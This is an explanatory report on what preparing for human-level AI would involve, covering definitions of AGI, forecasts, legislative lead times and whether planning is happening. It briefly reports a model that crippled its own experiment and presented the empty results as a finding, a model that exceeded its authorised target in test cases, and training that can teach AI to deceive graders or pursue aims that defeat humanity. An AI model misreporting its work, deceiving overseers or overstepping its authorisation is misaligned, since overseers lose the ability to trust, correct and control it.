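# Planning for human-level AI: what preparation would involve on different timelines, and whether it is happening

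## What counts as human-level AI, and what counts as a plan for it?

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do, about as well as they do it. Many sources call it artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Several companies are trying to build it, including OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. For years some researchers have urged governments and companies to work out, before it arrives, how to keep such systems under control and how to adapt law, jobs, public services and security to them. People disagree about when it will come, how much preparation can wait, and lately whether it is already here.

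Whether anyone is prepared depends on what counts as human-level AI and on what counts as a plan. People use both terms loosely.

### Human-level, transformative, superintelligent

Transformative AI is AI that changes the world drastically, whatever its exact abilities. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord puts the threshold at changes to civilisation as a whole. His examples are AI that could take over from humanity if it had the wrong aims, AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, and AI that has doubled the pace of technological progress. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

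These could arrive in any order. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Definition of AGI* that an AI able to engineer a pandemic pathogen, or to run a cyber campaign against a power grid, could come before or after AGI. Either system could be transformative even if it couldn't do an office job. A human-level system that cost too much to run widely might change little for a while.

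Some of the confusion comes from conflating how general a system is with how good it is. Musser explains in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models (the text-predicting programs behind chatbots) were general but barely articulate. Anyone who cares only about generality can say that AGI came years ago, as Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google does.

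The word "superintelligence" is also ambiguous in US government documents. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to write "superintelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so a federal paper about superintelligence may concern an ordinary chatbot. The order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now (Dickey, *AI by any other name?*), and some agencies were still using the old term after it was signed (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). This report uses "superintelligence" in its older sense.

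### One model, several verdicts

OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The company's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and Franzen (2026) reported in *'Welcome to the AGI era'* that OpenAI thinks Astra likely marks the onset of AGI. Astra's test scores seem to fit that view. According to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 98% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles without instructions.

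Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, then gave Astra some of its staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes tasks such as designing a graphic and planning a research project, which were graded by the standard Epoch applies to human employees. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over. Astra averaged 65%, level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, and Epoch would have rejected or revised Astra's work on every task if a person had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the output limit for the tested models so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented the blanks as a key finding about the models' abilities.

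*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise with six newer models, and none of them met the standard either.

Epoch is a single employer with unusual work, and many capable office workers would fail its tasks too. A score of 65% also doesn't mean the models are two-thirds of the way to human level, since they may be scoring on the easier parts. But human-level AI, as defined above, has to do people's work about as well as the people who do it, and a model whose every job needs checking and repair doesn't meet that standard. The models are improving, though. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right the first time, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

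So Astra arguably meets one definition of AGI and fails another. The definitions differ in what they measure, not only in how strict they are. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) sorted them by what each counts as achieving AGI: performance on tasks, replacement of paid workers, a level on a ladder of capabilities, a profile on psychological tests, or efficiency in learning new skills. The paper then used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that AI is already AGI because it beats a well-educated adult at many tasks. The claim held only under the task-performance definition.

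Part of that evidence is now out of date. The best competition entry of 2025 scored 24% on the ARC puzzles then in use, which measure how well a system learns new skills. Astra has since solved nearly all of a later set, though its score depends on the set-up. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software of ARC Prize, the body that runs the puzzles, and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. ARC Prize warns against treating a perfect score as proof of AGI.

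The best-known argument that AGI is already here predates Astra. In February 2026, *Nature* published a comment by four academics at the University of California San Diego, whose fields range from philosophy to computer science. According to Johnson's account for the university, they first argue that general intelligence does not require perfection, mastery of every subject, a human-like mechanism, or superhuman ability. No individual person is perfect or masters everything. They then look for evidence in three rising tiers: conversation good enough to pass for human; expert performance, such as olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problem solving in several fields; and revolutionary discoveries, which few humans ever make. They judged that the leading models had met the first two tiers, and that nobody requires more than this of a person.

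It is a good argument about intelligence but less useful for planning for the effects on work, as a comparison with Hendrycks and colleagues shows. They too take an individual as the standard, a well-educated adult, but they score ten mental abilities separately and weight them equally. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of 2025, scored 57%. It got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing but zero for storing new long-term memories, and even a brilliant worker who forgot each day's work overnight could be very hard to employ.

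The San Diego academics object that industry sets the bar by profitability and so demands more of machines than of people. Their objection seems right for the question they are asking. But a planner needs to know which work AI systems can take over, and publicly released models had not met that stricter test by December 2026. Unreleased models may be closer. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The company said the solution came from an internal model more capable than Astra, according to the AGI Society.

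### Why a vague threshold is still useful

Ord thinks the concept of human-level AI is worth keeping even if competent people can look at the same model and disagree about whether it qualifies. He compares the situation to hikers climbing a mountain whose peak rises through the clouds. From below, they can see the cloud clearly. As they climb, they notice a faint haze, then visibility shrinks metre by metre, and later the air begins to clear. Nobody can name the step at which they entered the cloud, but they were inside it at some point and above it later. Knowing about it in advance still helped them, because they roped themselves together for the stretch with poor visibility.

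In this picture, human-level AI is a cloud and superintelligence is the clear air above it. The concepts are most useful for planning while AI is still well below human level, and least useful as it gets close, when it is hard to tell whether it has reached the cloud. Ord thinks it is already "getting a bit misty".

Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, prefers the term "human-level AI" to "AGI" because "human-level" sounds vague, which prompts people to ask "human-level at what?" and how anyone would measure it. She welcomes those questions as long as nobody uses them to deny that AI systems are getting more capable.

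Preparing for human-level AI is sensible, but writing a law that takes effect "when AGI arrives" is bad drafting, because disagreement over whether it has arrived will be at its worst when the law is needed. Aguilera Briones adds that whoever sets the definition also sets the date on which contracts and regulations take effect. A precise definition is not enough. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly considered defining AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit, which an accountant could check, but Hendrycks and colleagues object that the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent. A better threshold would be observable and relevant to the harm the law addresses, such as the share of a given occupation's work that AI completes without correction.

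### Timelines, periods and takeoff

A timeline is an estimate of how long it will take to reach a stated level of AI. It is most useful as a spread of probabilities over years, because a single date hides the uncertainty. Ord's 80% range for transformative AI, for example, runs from 3 to 100 years.

The labels "short" and "long" have drifted too far to be much use. Before ChatGPT, by Toner's account, people with short timelines meant that very advanced AI might come within 10 or 20 years. Ord observes that many people with long timelines now say the same thing. Calendar dates are safer, and three periods will do:

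- arrival within 20 years, meaning by 2046;
- arrival in 20 to 100 years, from 2046 to 2126;
- arrival later than that, or never.

Someone who thinks AGI arrived in February 2026 belongs in the first period, along with someone who expects it in 2045. A planner can give weight to all the periods instead of betting on one. The periods call for different work mainly because different people would have to do it. If human-level AI comes within a few years, today's governments and companies will have to deal with it, largely with the laws and staff they have now. Nearly everyone in charge in 2090, if it comes then, is now a child or not yet born.

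Takeoff is the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence. The argument for a fast takeoff depends on AI doing AI research. Hendrycks and colleagues call a system "recursive AI" if it can do all AI research and development without human input. Such a system would build a markedly better one, which could then do the same.

The Cold Takes blog essay *Transformative AI issues (not just misalignment)* describes the loop in economic terms. For most of history, more resources fed more people, more people had more ideas, and more ideas produced more resources. The loop broke a couple of hundred years ago, when extra wealth began to make people richer instead of increasing the population. AI that could invent things would restore the loop, since wealth can buy more AI. The essay suggests that hundreds of years of technical progress might then take months.

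Takeoff could also be slow if AI progress depends on something that is hard to speed up, such as building chip factories, expanding the electricity supply or running experiments that take time. A government could then see what it got wrong after human-level AI arrives and pass laws to fix it, whereas in a fast takeoff it would have to rely on what it had prepared beforehand.

### Safety and integration are separate jobs

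Making an AI system safe means getting it to do what people intend and to stay within the limits they set. Integration planning means deciding in advance how law, work, public services and security will adapt to human-level AI without serious harm. People often discuss both as "AI safety", but either can fail while the other succeeds.

Even if every AI system does exactly as its owner asks, millions of people could lose their wages within a few years as employers use AI for accounts, insurance claims and programming. A benefits system meant for short gaps between jobs could not support them. The Cold Takes essay asks whether countries should set up new programmes, such as a universal basic income, in advance. It is lukewarm about the idea, partly because it questions how large such unemployment will be, and partly because it sees no clear reason why the laws would be easier to pass now than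 later.

Now suppose a country has handled the social side well, with income support, clear liability rules, and AI at work in its hospitals, tax offices and power grid. But the AI systems have aims that nobody intended. According to the essay, this could happen because developers train AI by trial and error. When graders are mistaken, they reward wrong answers that match their mistake, and this can unintentionally train a system to deceive them. In this country, successful integration makes the failure worse because it has put the faulty systems in all of these places.

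The essay's author gives priority to misaligned AI, meaning AI with dangerous aims of its own, arguing that the other problems hardly matter if such AI defeats humanity. That is a reasonable way to rank the dangers, but the lower-ranked problems still need work, and progress on misalignment is little evidence of progress on them. OpenAI reports that its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, went beyond its authorised target in 48% of test cases, and that Astra did so in none. This is good news about control, but it has no bearing on what happens to workers such as payroll clerks.

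### What makes a plan a working plan

Governments and companies produce many documents about advanced AI, and having "plan" or "strategy" in the title doesn't show that a document is a plan. The standard used here, the working plan, is this report's own and not an official one. A working plan has five parts, and London's defence against tidal floods has all of them. That defence includes the Thames Barrier, a row of steel gates across the river that stay open to shipping until a dangerous tide is approaching.

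| Part | What it requires | The Thames Barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible body | A named organisation with the job of acting | The Environment Agency |
| Trigger | An observable condition that starts the action | A forecast of tide, storm surge and river flow that together pass a set level |
| Prepared action | A step worked out in advance | Closing the gates before the high tide arrives |
| Resources | Money, staff, equipment and legal powers already in place | The gates, a standing crew and a public budget |
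| Rehearsal or test | A trial run before the emergency | Regular test closures |

London would have a problem if any row were missing. Without the trigger, for example, officials would have to argue about whether a tide was bad enough to act on while the water was rising. A government whose AI policy begins "when AGI arrives" would similarly have to argue about whether AGI had arrived.

Other documents about floods can be valuable without being plans. A statement of principles might rank lives above property, which helps to settle what the barrier is for but doesn't assign anyone a task when a surge comes. A forecast might put the chance of a severe surge at 1% a year, which helps engineers choose the trigger and the height of the gates. A set of scenarios might describe the estuary in 2100 under several sea levels, so that planners can see which levels would be too high for the gates. The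 British government has written scenarios of this kind for AI. None of these documents protects anyone until an organisation turns it into actions that the organisation has the means to carry out.

The yardstick measures only whether a plan could be carried out, so a plan for the wrong emergency can still pass. Britain had a national strategy for pandemic influenza and tested its response in a 2016 exercise called Cygnus, but the pandemic that arrived in 2020 was a coronavirus. Planners for human-level AI are more at risk of this kind of error than flood engineers, who have centuries of tides to learn from.

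## Why prepare before anyone knows the date?

The best-known case for early preparation is *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, a 2014 newspaper article by the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They imagined a superior alien civilisation sending humanity the message "We'll arrive in a few decades." Humanity would hardly reply that the aliens should call when they got here and that it would leave the lights on, but the four wrote that this was more or less what was happening with AI. They could find little serious research on the subject outside a few non-profit institutes.

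Russell later revised the joke in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. In that version, which Henshall retells in a profile for *TIME*, the aliens email that they will arrive in 30 to 50 years and get an automatic reply that humanity is out of the office. In March 2023, Russell and more than 30,000 others signed an open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments. Governments then began to listen, and Russell said that humanity had "returned to the office".

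The comparison leaves out the main difficulty, which is that people still disagree about whether human-level AI is coming and roughly when. An announcement from aliens that they were on their way would settle both questions.

The Asilomar principles, a list of 23 guidelines for AI published in 2017, include a more formal version of this argument. The importance principle holds that advanced AI could profoundly change the history of life on Earth and that people should plan for it "with commensurate care and resources". Conn (2017) asked AI researchers about the principle in *Preparing for the Biggest Change in Human History*, and most agreed with it. Toby Walsh replied that it would be just as true of the steam engine, the internet or fire. His objection is fair, because the principle is a reason to take the subject seriously but not a reason to start preparing in one decade instead of another.

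Forecasts for advanced AI have since shortened. Toner's *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short* (*Rising Tide*, April 2025) describes an 8,500-word post from 2016 defending the claim that advanced AI had a more than 10% chance of arriving by 2036. Opponents saw no sign that it would arrive within 30 years and called preparation a waste of time. Toner thinks both positions were reasonable then. By the time she published the essay, expecting human-level AI in the 2030s counted as a long timeline. Advocates of preparation had always said it could take years or decades, so even the sceptics' dates now fell within the time it might need. One reader objected that timelines had shortened mainly in technology circles, citing a room of computational physicists who laughed in early 2025 when someone asked whether AI might soon replace them.

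### The argument in four premises

Stripped of aliens, the argument for starting before the date is known has four premises:

1. **High stakes.** Human-level AI could do very great good or harm.
2. **Irreversibility.** Some of the harm would be permanent.
3. **Long lead times.** The lead time of a safeguard is how long it takes to go from first proposal to working practice. For some safeguards this is many years.
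4. **Late warning.** Evidence clear enough to convince most people may appear only shortly before human-level AI does, or afterwards.

Waiting for clear evidence is safe if the evidence arrives early enough to leave time to prepare. If a safeguard takes seven years to put in place and the evidence arrives three years before it is needed, anyone who waited will be four years late. Being late is tolerable if society can repair the damage afterwards, so the case for starting early depends partly on whether the damage would be irreversible. It also depends on the stakes being high enough to justify the risk, since an early start may waste money on something that never happens.

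Societies often regulate a technology late and still bring its harms under control. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on environmental and safety rules, gives the example of cars, millions of which were polluting the air before governments made manufacturers clean them up. But the article counts this as success only where the environment can withstand the delay without a sudden or irreversible collapse. AI could cause both repairable and irreversible harm. A government that is two years late with income support for laid-off workers can partly repair the harm by backdating the payments, but it has no similar remedy if an AI system with dangerous aims has escaped human control.

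The history of forecasts supports the premise that warning may come late. In Russell's 2019 analogy, the aliens who stand for human-level AI were due between 2049 and 2069. A cautious official who took the earliest date and wanted ten years to prepare would have planned to start in 2039. By 2025, Toner was describing the 2030s as the late end of the debate. Forecasts can move later again, and an official who had already started preparing would then have started too soon. That would cost some money, but starting too late could cost much more.

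### Lead time: the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act shows how long one safeguard can take. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021. Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689* records that the EU adopted it in spring 2024 and that it entered into force on 1 August 2024. Most of its duties did not yet apply. Under the original timetable in the European Union's *EU AI Act* (2024), the bans on certain practices applied from February 2025 and the rules for general-purpose models from August 2025. The main duties on "high-risk" systems were to follow in August 2026 for uses such as hiring, and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

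The European Union postponed those last two dates. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the high-risk duties apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and from 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Lawmakers blamed delays in producing technical standards for compliance and in creating the national authorities that supervise companies. Older AI in certain large EU computer systems has until the end of 2030, almost ten years after the proposal, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

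The AI Act's main duties apply to the listed uses about 6 years 7 months after the law was proposed, and to products after about 7 years 3 months. Counting back from three possible arrival dates for human-level AI gives, for each date, the latest month in which someone could have proposed a similar law and had it working in time.

| Human-level AI arrives at the start of | Latest proposal, uses such as hiring | Latest proposal, regulated products |
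|---|---|---|
| 2030 | May 2023 | September 2022 |
| 2040 | May 2033 | September 2032 |
| 2060 | May 2053 | September 2052 |

If human-level AI arrives in 2030, a law moving at the pace of the EU's AI Act would have to have been proposed by September 2022, two months before the release of ChatGPT, for its main duties to be in effect in time. If the Commission proposed a new law in December 2026 and it moved at the same pace, its main duties would take effect between mid-2033 and early 2034. Even bans, the fastest part of the AI Act to take effect, would not apply until September 2030.

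The table assumes that the first attempt works, so it may overstate how much time there is to prepare for human-level AI in 2040. A government that starts now has thirteen years, which is enough for one full cycle and most of a second, so it can get a law wrong, see how, and largely replace it. A government that starts in 2033 has time for only one attempt.

One law from a union of 27 countries is weak evidence about lead times in general. Lawmakers can act much faster in an emergency if much of the work is already done. Britain's Coronavirus Act passed six days after ministers introduced it in March 2020, but it drew on a pandemic influenza bill that officials had drafted after the Cygnus exercise. The EU was also quicker the second time. The Commission proposed the 2026 regulation in November 2025, and its bans took effect on 2 December 2026. They cover AI systems that make sexual images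 of real people without consent or child sexual abuse material.

However, the seven years don't include the time it took to persuade anyone to propose the law, and they were for a safeguard that lawyers already knew how to write. Nobody can say how long it will take to develop a reliable method of checking an AI system's aims, because researchers haven't yet found one.

### Overpopulation on Mars

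Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, told a conference that worrying about killer robots "is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars" (Fortune, 2016). He didn't mind other people forming committees on the subject, but he didn't want to sit on one. According to Jezebel's *The case against killer robots*, Ng said AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, but that was so far off that he didn't know how to work on it productively.

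Ng claims that the problem is remote and that nobody can do useful work on it yet. Russell answers the first claim in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, an extract from his 2019 book. He argues that when to start depends on how long preparation takes as well as on when the problem arrives. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work on a defence, because nobody would know how long it would take. Russell also thinks Mars is the wrong comparison, because no one is moving billions of people there, whereas companies are spending heavily to build more capable AI. He thinks a closer parallel would be a project to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe.

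Events have also made "hundreds of years" look too long. Ng later called fears of catastrophe "vastly overhyped" in his *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*. That claim is about the danger itself, so a short timeline doesn't refute it.

His doubt about whether productive work was possible was the stronger part of the objection, and the asteroid comparison doesn't answer it. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path decades ahead, but AI researchers in 2014 could not have known that the leading systems of 2026 would grow out of programs trained to predict text. Some of the safety work they might have done then would have suited a different kind of system. The doubt is weaker now that there are capable models to test. It was never a strong argument against preparing institutions, because a benefits office that can cope with sudden mass unemployment is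 useful however the software that causes it is designed.

### Rules for the wrong technology

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described the dilemma now named after him. Early in a technology's life, society could control it but knows too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are plain, businesses and habits have grown up around the technology, and "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), a scientific review with more than 100 expert contributors, describes a similar "evidence dilemma", in which acting early can entrench measures that don't work and waiting can leave people exposed.

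Opponents of early rules stress how little anyone knows about future AI, and they can cite the EU's AI Act, which the Commission drafted before ChatGPT existed. *The Goldilocks zone of governing technology* (2025) criticises the Act's categories for relying on the assumption that regulators can define and contain risk in advance. Lawmakers missed at least one risk. Apps that turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes spread widely after the EU adopted the Act, so the Act needed new bans in 2026.

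But the dilemma is just as much an argument against waiting. Its second half is that control has become expensive by the time the harm is clear, which gives a reason for the premise about late warning. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out that Collingridge didn't regard the problem as hopeless. Genus and Stirling complain that people cite the dilemma far more than they engage with his remedies, which were mostly ways to make mistakes less damaging. He recommended keeping several technical options open, preferring many small units to a few huge ones that need specialised infrastructure, and choosing systems that still perform tolerably when someone has made an error. A hospital that moves its records to AI follows this advice if it keeps paying staff who can run them without it.

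History also suggests that early rules are more likely to fit when they address harms regulators already understand. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, governments have managed new technologies well where the way they cause harm was already familiar. For example, regulators may not understand a new factory process, but they understand the chemicals it releases. This is partly true of AI. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review of a book on global AI governance, notes that AI mostly speeds up and changes activities that existing jurisdictions cover. Regulators therefore already know what fraud or unfair dismissal looks like, but they have no such precedent for an AI system that pursues aims nobody gave it.

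The law review article also identifies successes in civil aviation and nuclear power. A few competent organisations ran the dangerous equipment, so engineers could build in several layers of protection. Similarly, only a few companies train the most powerful AI models, while AI is used across the whole economy. Early rules therefore seem more likely to work for training than for use, where regulators would have to guess at thousands of applications.

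Some rules also produce the missing knowledge. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) treats a lack of evidence as a reason to act and sets out 15 objectives for policies that would gather it. A duty to document tests or report serious accidents can be useful under almost any technical design. In *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser (2026) go further and want to rebuild regulators so that they constantly observe, learn and adjust. This is sensible, but industry can press for adjustable rules to be weakened. The EU's 2026 regulation both added bans and postponed duties.

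### Competition with present needs

Preparation takes money, attention and officials' time that could go to harms AI already causes. Toner recalls that people with long timelines wanted to focus on bias, surveillance and poor labour conditions. Ng was harsher, telling the Stanford Graduate School of Business in 2017 that hype about evil AI was being used to "whitewash" the more serious issue of job displacement.

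This objection to preparing for human-level AI partly fails, because lost jobs are one of the things to prepare for. Much of the other work also helps with today's AI. Officials who can test an AI system for dangerous abilities could test a hiring tool for bias, and a rule requiring companies to report accidents would cover both current and later systems. Several of the researchers Conn interviewed expected AI to bring profound change well before it was "advanced".

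The objection that preparation diverts effort from present harms does hold for some projects. A specialist who spends a year on the control of superintelligence isn't spending it on wage theft by scheduling software. Roman Yampolskiy told Conn that it is "impossible to over-prepare" for human-level AI, but that can't be right, since all preparation takes time or money and some of it will be useless.

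Still, there is reason to expect ordinary incentives to produce too little preparation. *Social Control of Technological Risks* observes that an innovation's benefits tend to come immediately and go to identifiable owners, while its harms tend to be delayed and shared by everyone. A company can sell an AI accountant this year, but governments have to deliberately pay for a well-prepared benefits system because nobody can sell one.

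### What gains from an early start

Ng's doubt and the worry about present needs are both about which work to do first. Ord addressed that question in July 2014 in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*. Existential risks are threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, but his reasoning applies to most distant problems.

One consideration favours delay. People are nearsighted about time, Ord argues: the further off a threat is, the harder it is to see its form, its likelihood and the best ways to tackle it. Someone who spends a decade on AI safety may learn that another part of the problem mattered more, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway. Against this he sets four reasons to start early:

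- **Course setting** means working out whether effort is going in the right direction. The sooner a correction comes, the less effort goes the wrong way.
- **Self-improvement** means gaining lasting abilities, as a student does by taking a degree at the start of a career.
- **Growth** means using resources to get more of them, by investing money or recruiting people. Ord thought that one early hour of recruiting might yield a hundred hours of later work.
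- **Serial depth** is the number of steps that have to happen in order. Builders can't start the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth.

He guessed that specific research done in 2014 could be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, while work on growth or direction could be worth ten times as much done early. He called these rough figures plausible, but they aren't based on measurements. He also allowed for exceptions, such as early research to find out whether a risk is real. A reader of the version cross-posted from the Global Priorities Project added that people learn things from concrete research that they can't learn from planning, and that it attracts people who want to do more of it.

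For a government, course setting would include deciding which ministry is responsible for what. Self-improvement would include hiring and training people who can test models, and growth would include funding doctoral students who will later supervise others. The detailed work can usually wait, because the exact rate of a new benefit or the design of a retraining scheme for one occupation depends on which jobs AI turns out to do well.

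Ord felt least sure about the serial depth factor. The business examples he knew suggested a couple of years at most. The AI Act suggests that legislation takes longer, because standards writers wait for the legal text, companies wait for the standards, and an authority has to exist before it can employ inspectors. A government can't recover all of that time by hiring more people at the end.

Ord's advice has also dated, as he would have predicted. He relied on a survey of 174 experts whose median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, and he called the 25 to 35 years ahead a long time. Much less time may now be left, and researchers can see the systems they have to make safe, so specific work is at less of a disadvantage. In a 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, Ord wanted governments to hedge against early arrival while also building the institutions and treaties that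 take many years.

### Which premises matter in each period

If human-level AI arrives **by 2046**, all four premises apply, but their roles depend on when in that period it arrives. If it arrives around 2030, a new law modelled on the AI Act would come too late. Long lead times then favour measures that need no new institution: amending existing laws, using existing powers, and drafting emergency legislation in advance. The case for acting rests on the stakes and on irreversibility, which should also set the priorities, with permanent harms addressed before repairable ones. If it arrives around 2040, lead times are the main reason to prepare now. A safeguard that takes seven years to put in place can still be ready, with time to correct it, if work starts soon.

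If human-level AI arrives **between 2046 and 2126**, the time needed to put a single law in place is a poor reason to hurry. A government preparing for 2060 could wait until the early 2050s to propose one, if it were sure of the date. But it needs to avoid hard-to-reverse commitments now, because hospitals, banks and armies are already building AI into their work and will depend on it more every year. The main reasons to prepare early are therefore that some commitments are hard to reverse and that warning may come late. These reasons justify keeping alternatives open, watching for signs of faster progress, and training people who will train their successors, but not writing detailed rules for machines that nobody can yet describe.

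If human-level AI comes **after 2126 or never**, the argument for preparing rests almost entirely on high stakes, and that argument alone is as indiscriminate as Walsh said. Preparation then has to be justified in other ways, by reducing the harm that present AI does or by making governments better at handling shocks of any kind.

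## How should planners use forecasts that disagree?

The attention each of the three periods deserves depends on how likely human-level AI is to arrive in it, and forecasters disagree widely about that. In spring 2026, one expert panel's median forecast was that AGI would arrive by 2050. In November, a group of specialist forecasters put the chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Planners can work out which of their decisions depend on who is right, even though they can't settle the dispute.

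### What AI can do in December 2026

AI is strongest where a computer can check the answer. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) recounts in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI models in 2024 could barely solve any problems in a high-school mathematics competition. In autumn 2026, OpenAI's AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours. Patel also quotes Ord's remark that there is still very little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or finding profound new fields of mathematics.

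Office work is harder to check, and no public model met the standard in Epoch's office-work tests. Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, but in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) he calls it "totally wrong" to think that a system like GPT-6 can automate all white-collar work.

AI research falls in between. Choosing what to try takes judgement, but a computer can often check whether a change has made a model better. Anthropic reported that its Claude models led more than 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, studied the company for 11 weeks from August to October. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic is now improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively estimates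 that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

Several of the newest forecasts rely on that finding, so its weaknesses matter. Lorica (2026) lists them in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. The speed-up could be from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also used its right to redact METR's report to remove most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. AI is very probably speeding up AI research at Anthropic, but outsiders can't check by how much.

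### The newest forecasts

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, responded to METR in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They forecast two thresholds. A company has a "superhuman AI researcher" when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. "Top-expert-dominating AI" is better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks. The group changed its mind quickly. Daniel Kokotajlo, its best-known member, had a median forecast in April of mid-2028 for a weaker threshold, AI that could replace a leading company's software engineers, according to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

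Others moved in the same direction. Paul Christiano, who invented the technique of training AI on human feedback and recently joined OpenAI's board, gave his forecast in the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) that timelines had shortened, but worried that some people were overreacting. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, was more doubtful when he debated Kokotajlo in the podcast episode *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026).

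The expert panel's forecast comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Superforecasters are people with outstanding records at predicting world events. The panel's definition of AGI appears in Lee (2026), *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean article about how anyone could score the prediction "AGI 2027". The investor Nathan Benaich made that prediction in October in his annual *State of AI Report*. He didn't define AGI, but the forecasts below do state a threshold.

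| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Threshold | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toby Ord | March 2026 | Transformative AI (able to take over the world, and doubling the pace of science) | Median 2038 |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel | April–May 2026 | AI that beats the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical tasks, for at most five times the cost of a person | Median 2050 |
| Lifland and colleagues | 10 November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely during 2027 |
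| Lifland and colleagues | 10 November 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Patel | 13 November 2026 | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Christiano | 16 November 2026 | Superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government | 1 in 3 within a year |
| Mowshowitz | 18 November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
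| Kokotajlo | 27 November 2026 | AI more competent than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil | 27 November 2026 | AI more competent than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | 27 November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 |

In 2022 and again in 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked thousands of AI researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. According to Ord's essay for Forethought, the typical forecast date moved about 30% closer in that year, but the combined 80% range still ran from years to centuries. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the average forecast of the time until AGI fell from about 50 years to about 5 within five years.

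Part of the spread in the table comes from the different thresholds. A superhuman AI researcher might still be no use in a hospital, and the expert panel's threshold includes a limit on cost that the others lack. Unusually, the panel members estimated how likely it was that more than half of them would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists, and in which year that would happen if it did. That agreement may come years after AGI is first built.

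The earliest forecasts are also conditional on nobody intervening. Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, and Christiano's 1 in 3 applies to the current path. A government that might intervene shouldn't read these forecasts as unconditional predictions.

Forecasters disagree even when they use the same threshold. Kokotajlo thinks AI will more likely than not beat every human expert before 2029, while Erdil puts the odds at about four to one against. They agreed that the gap is small for practical purposes, because society needs a sensible plan on either view.

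### What the forecasters disagree about

The main question is whether AI research can keep speeding itself up. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra explains the case for a short timeline. She argues that for progress to double, researchers must be working much more than twice as fast. Cotra works at METR but took no part in its study of Anthropic.

1. A model's capability depends on how much computing power goes into training it and on how efficient the training methods are. If computing power grows no faster than before, better methods have to supply all the extra progress. Those methods must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast as they used to.
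2. Finding better methods takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter equally, so that progress rises with the square root of labour. Methods that improve two to three times as fast then need four to nine times the labour.
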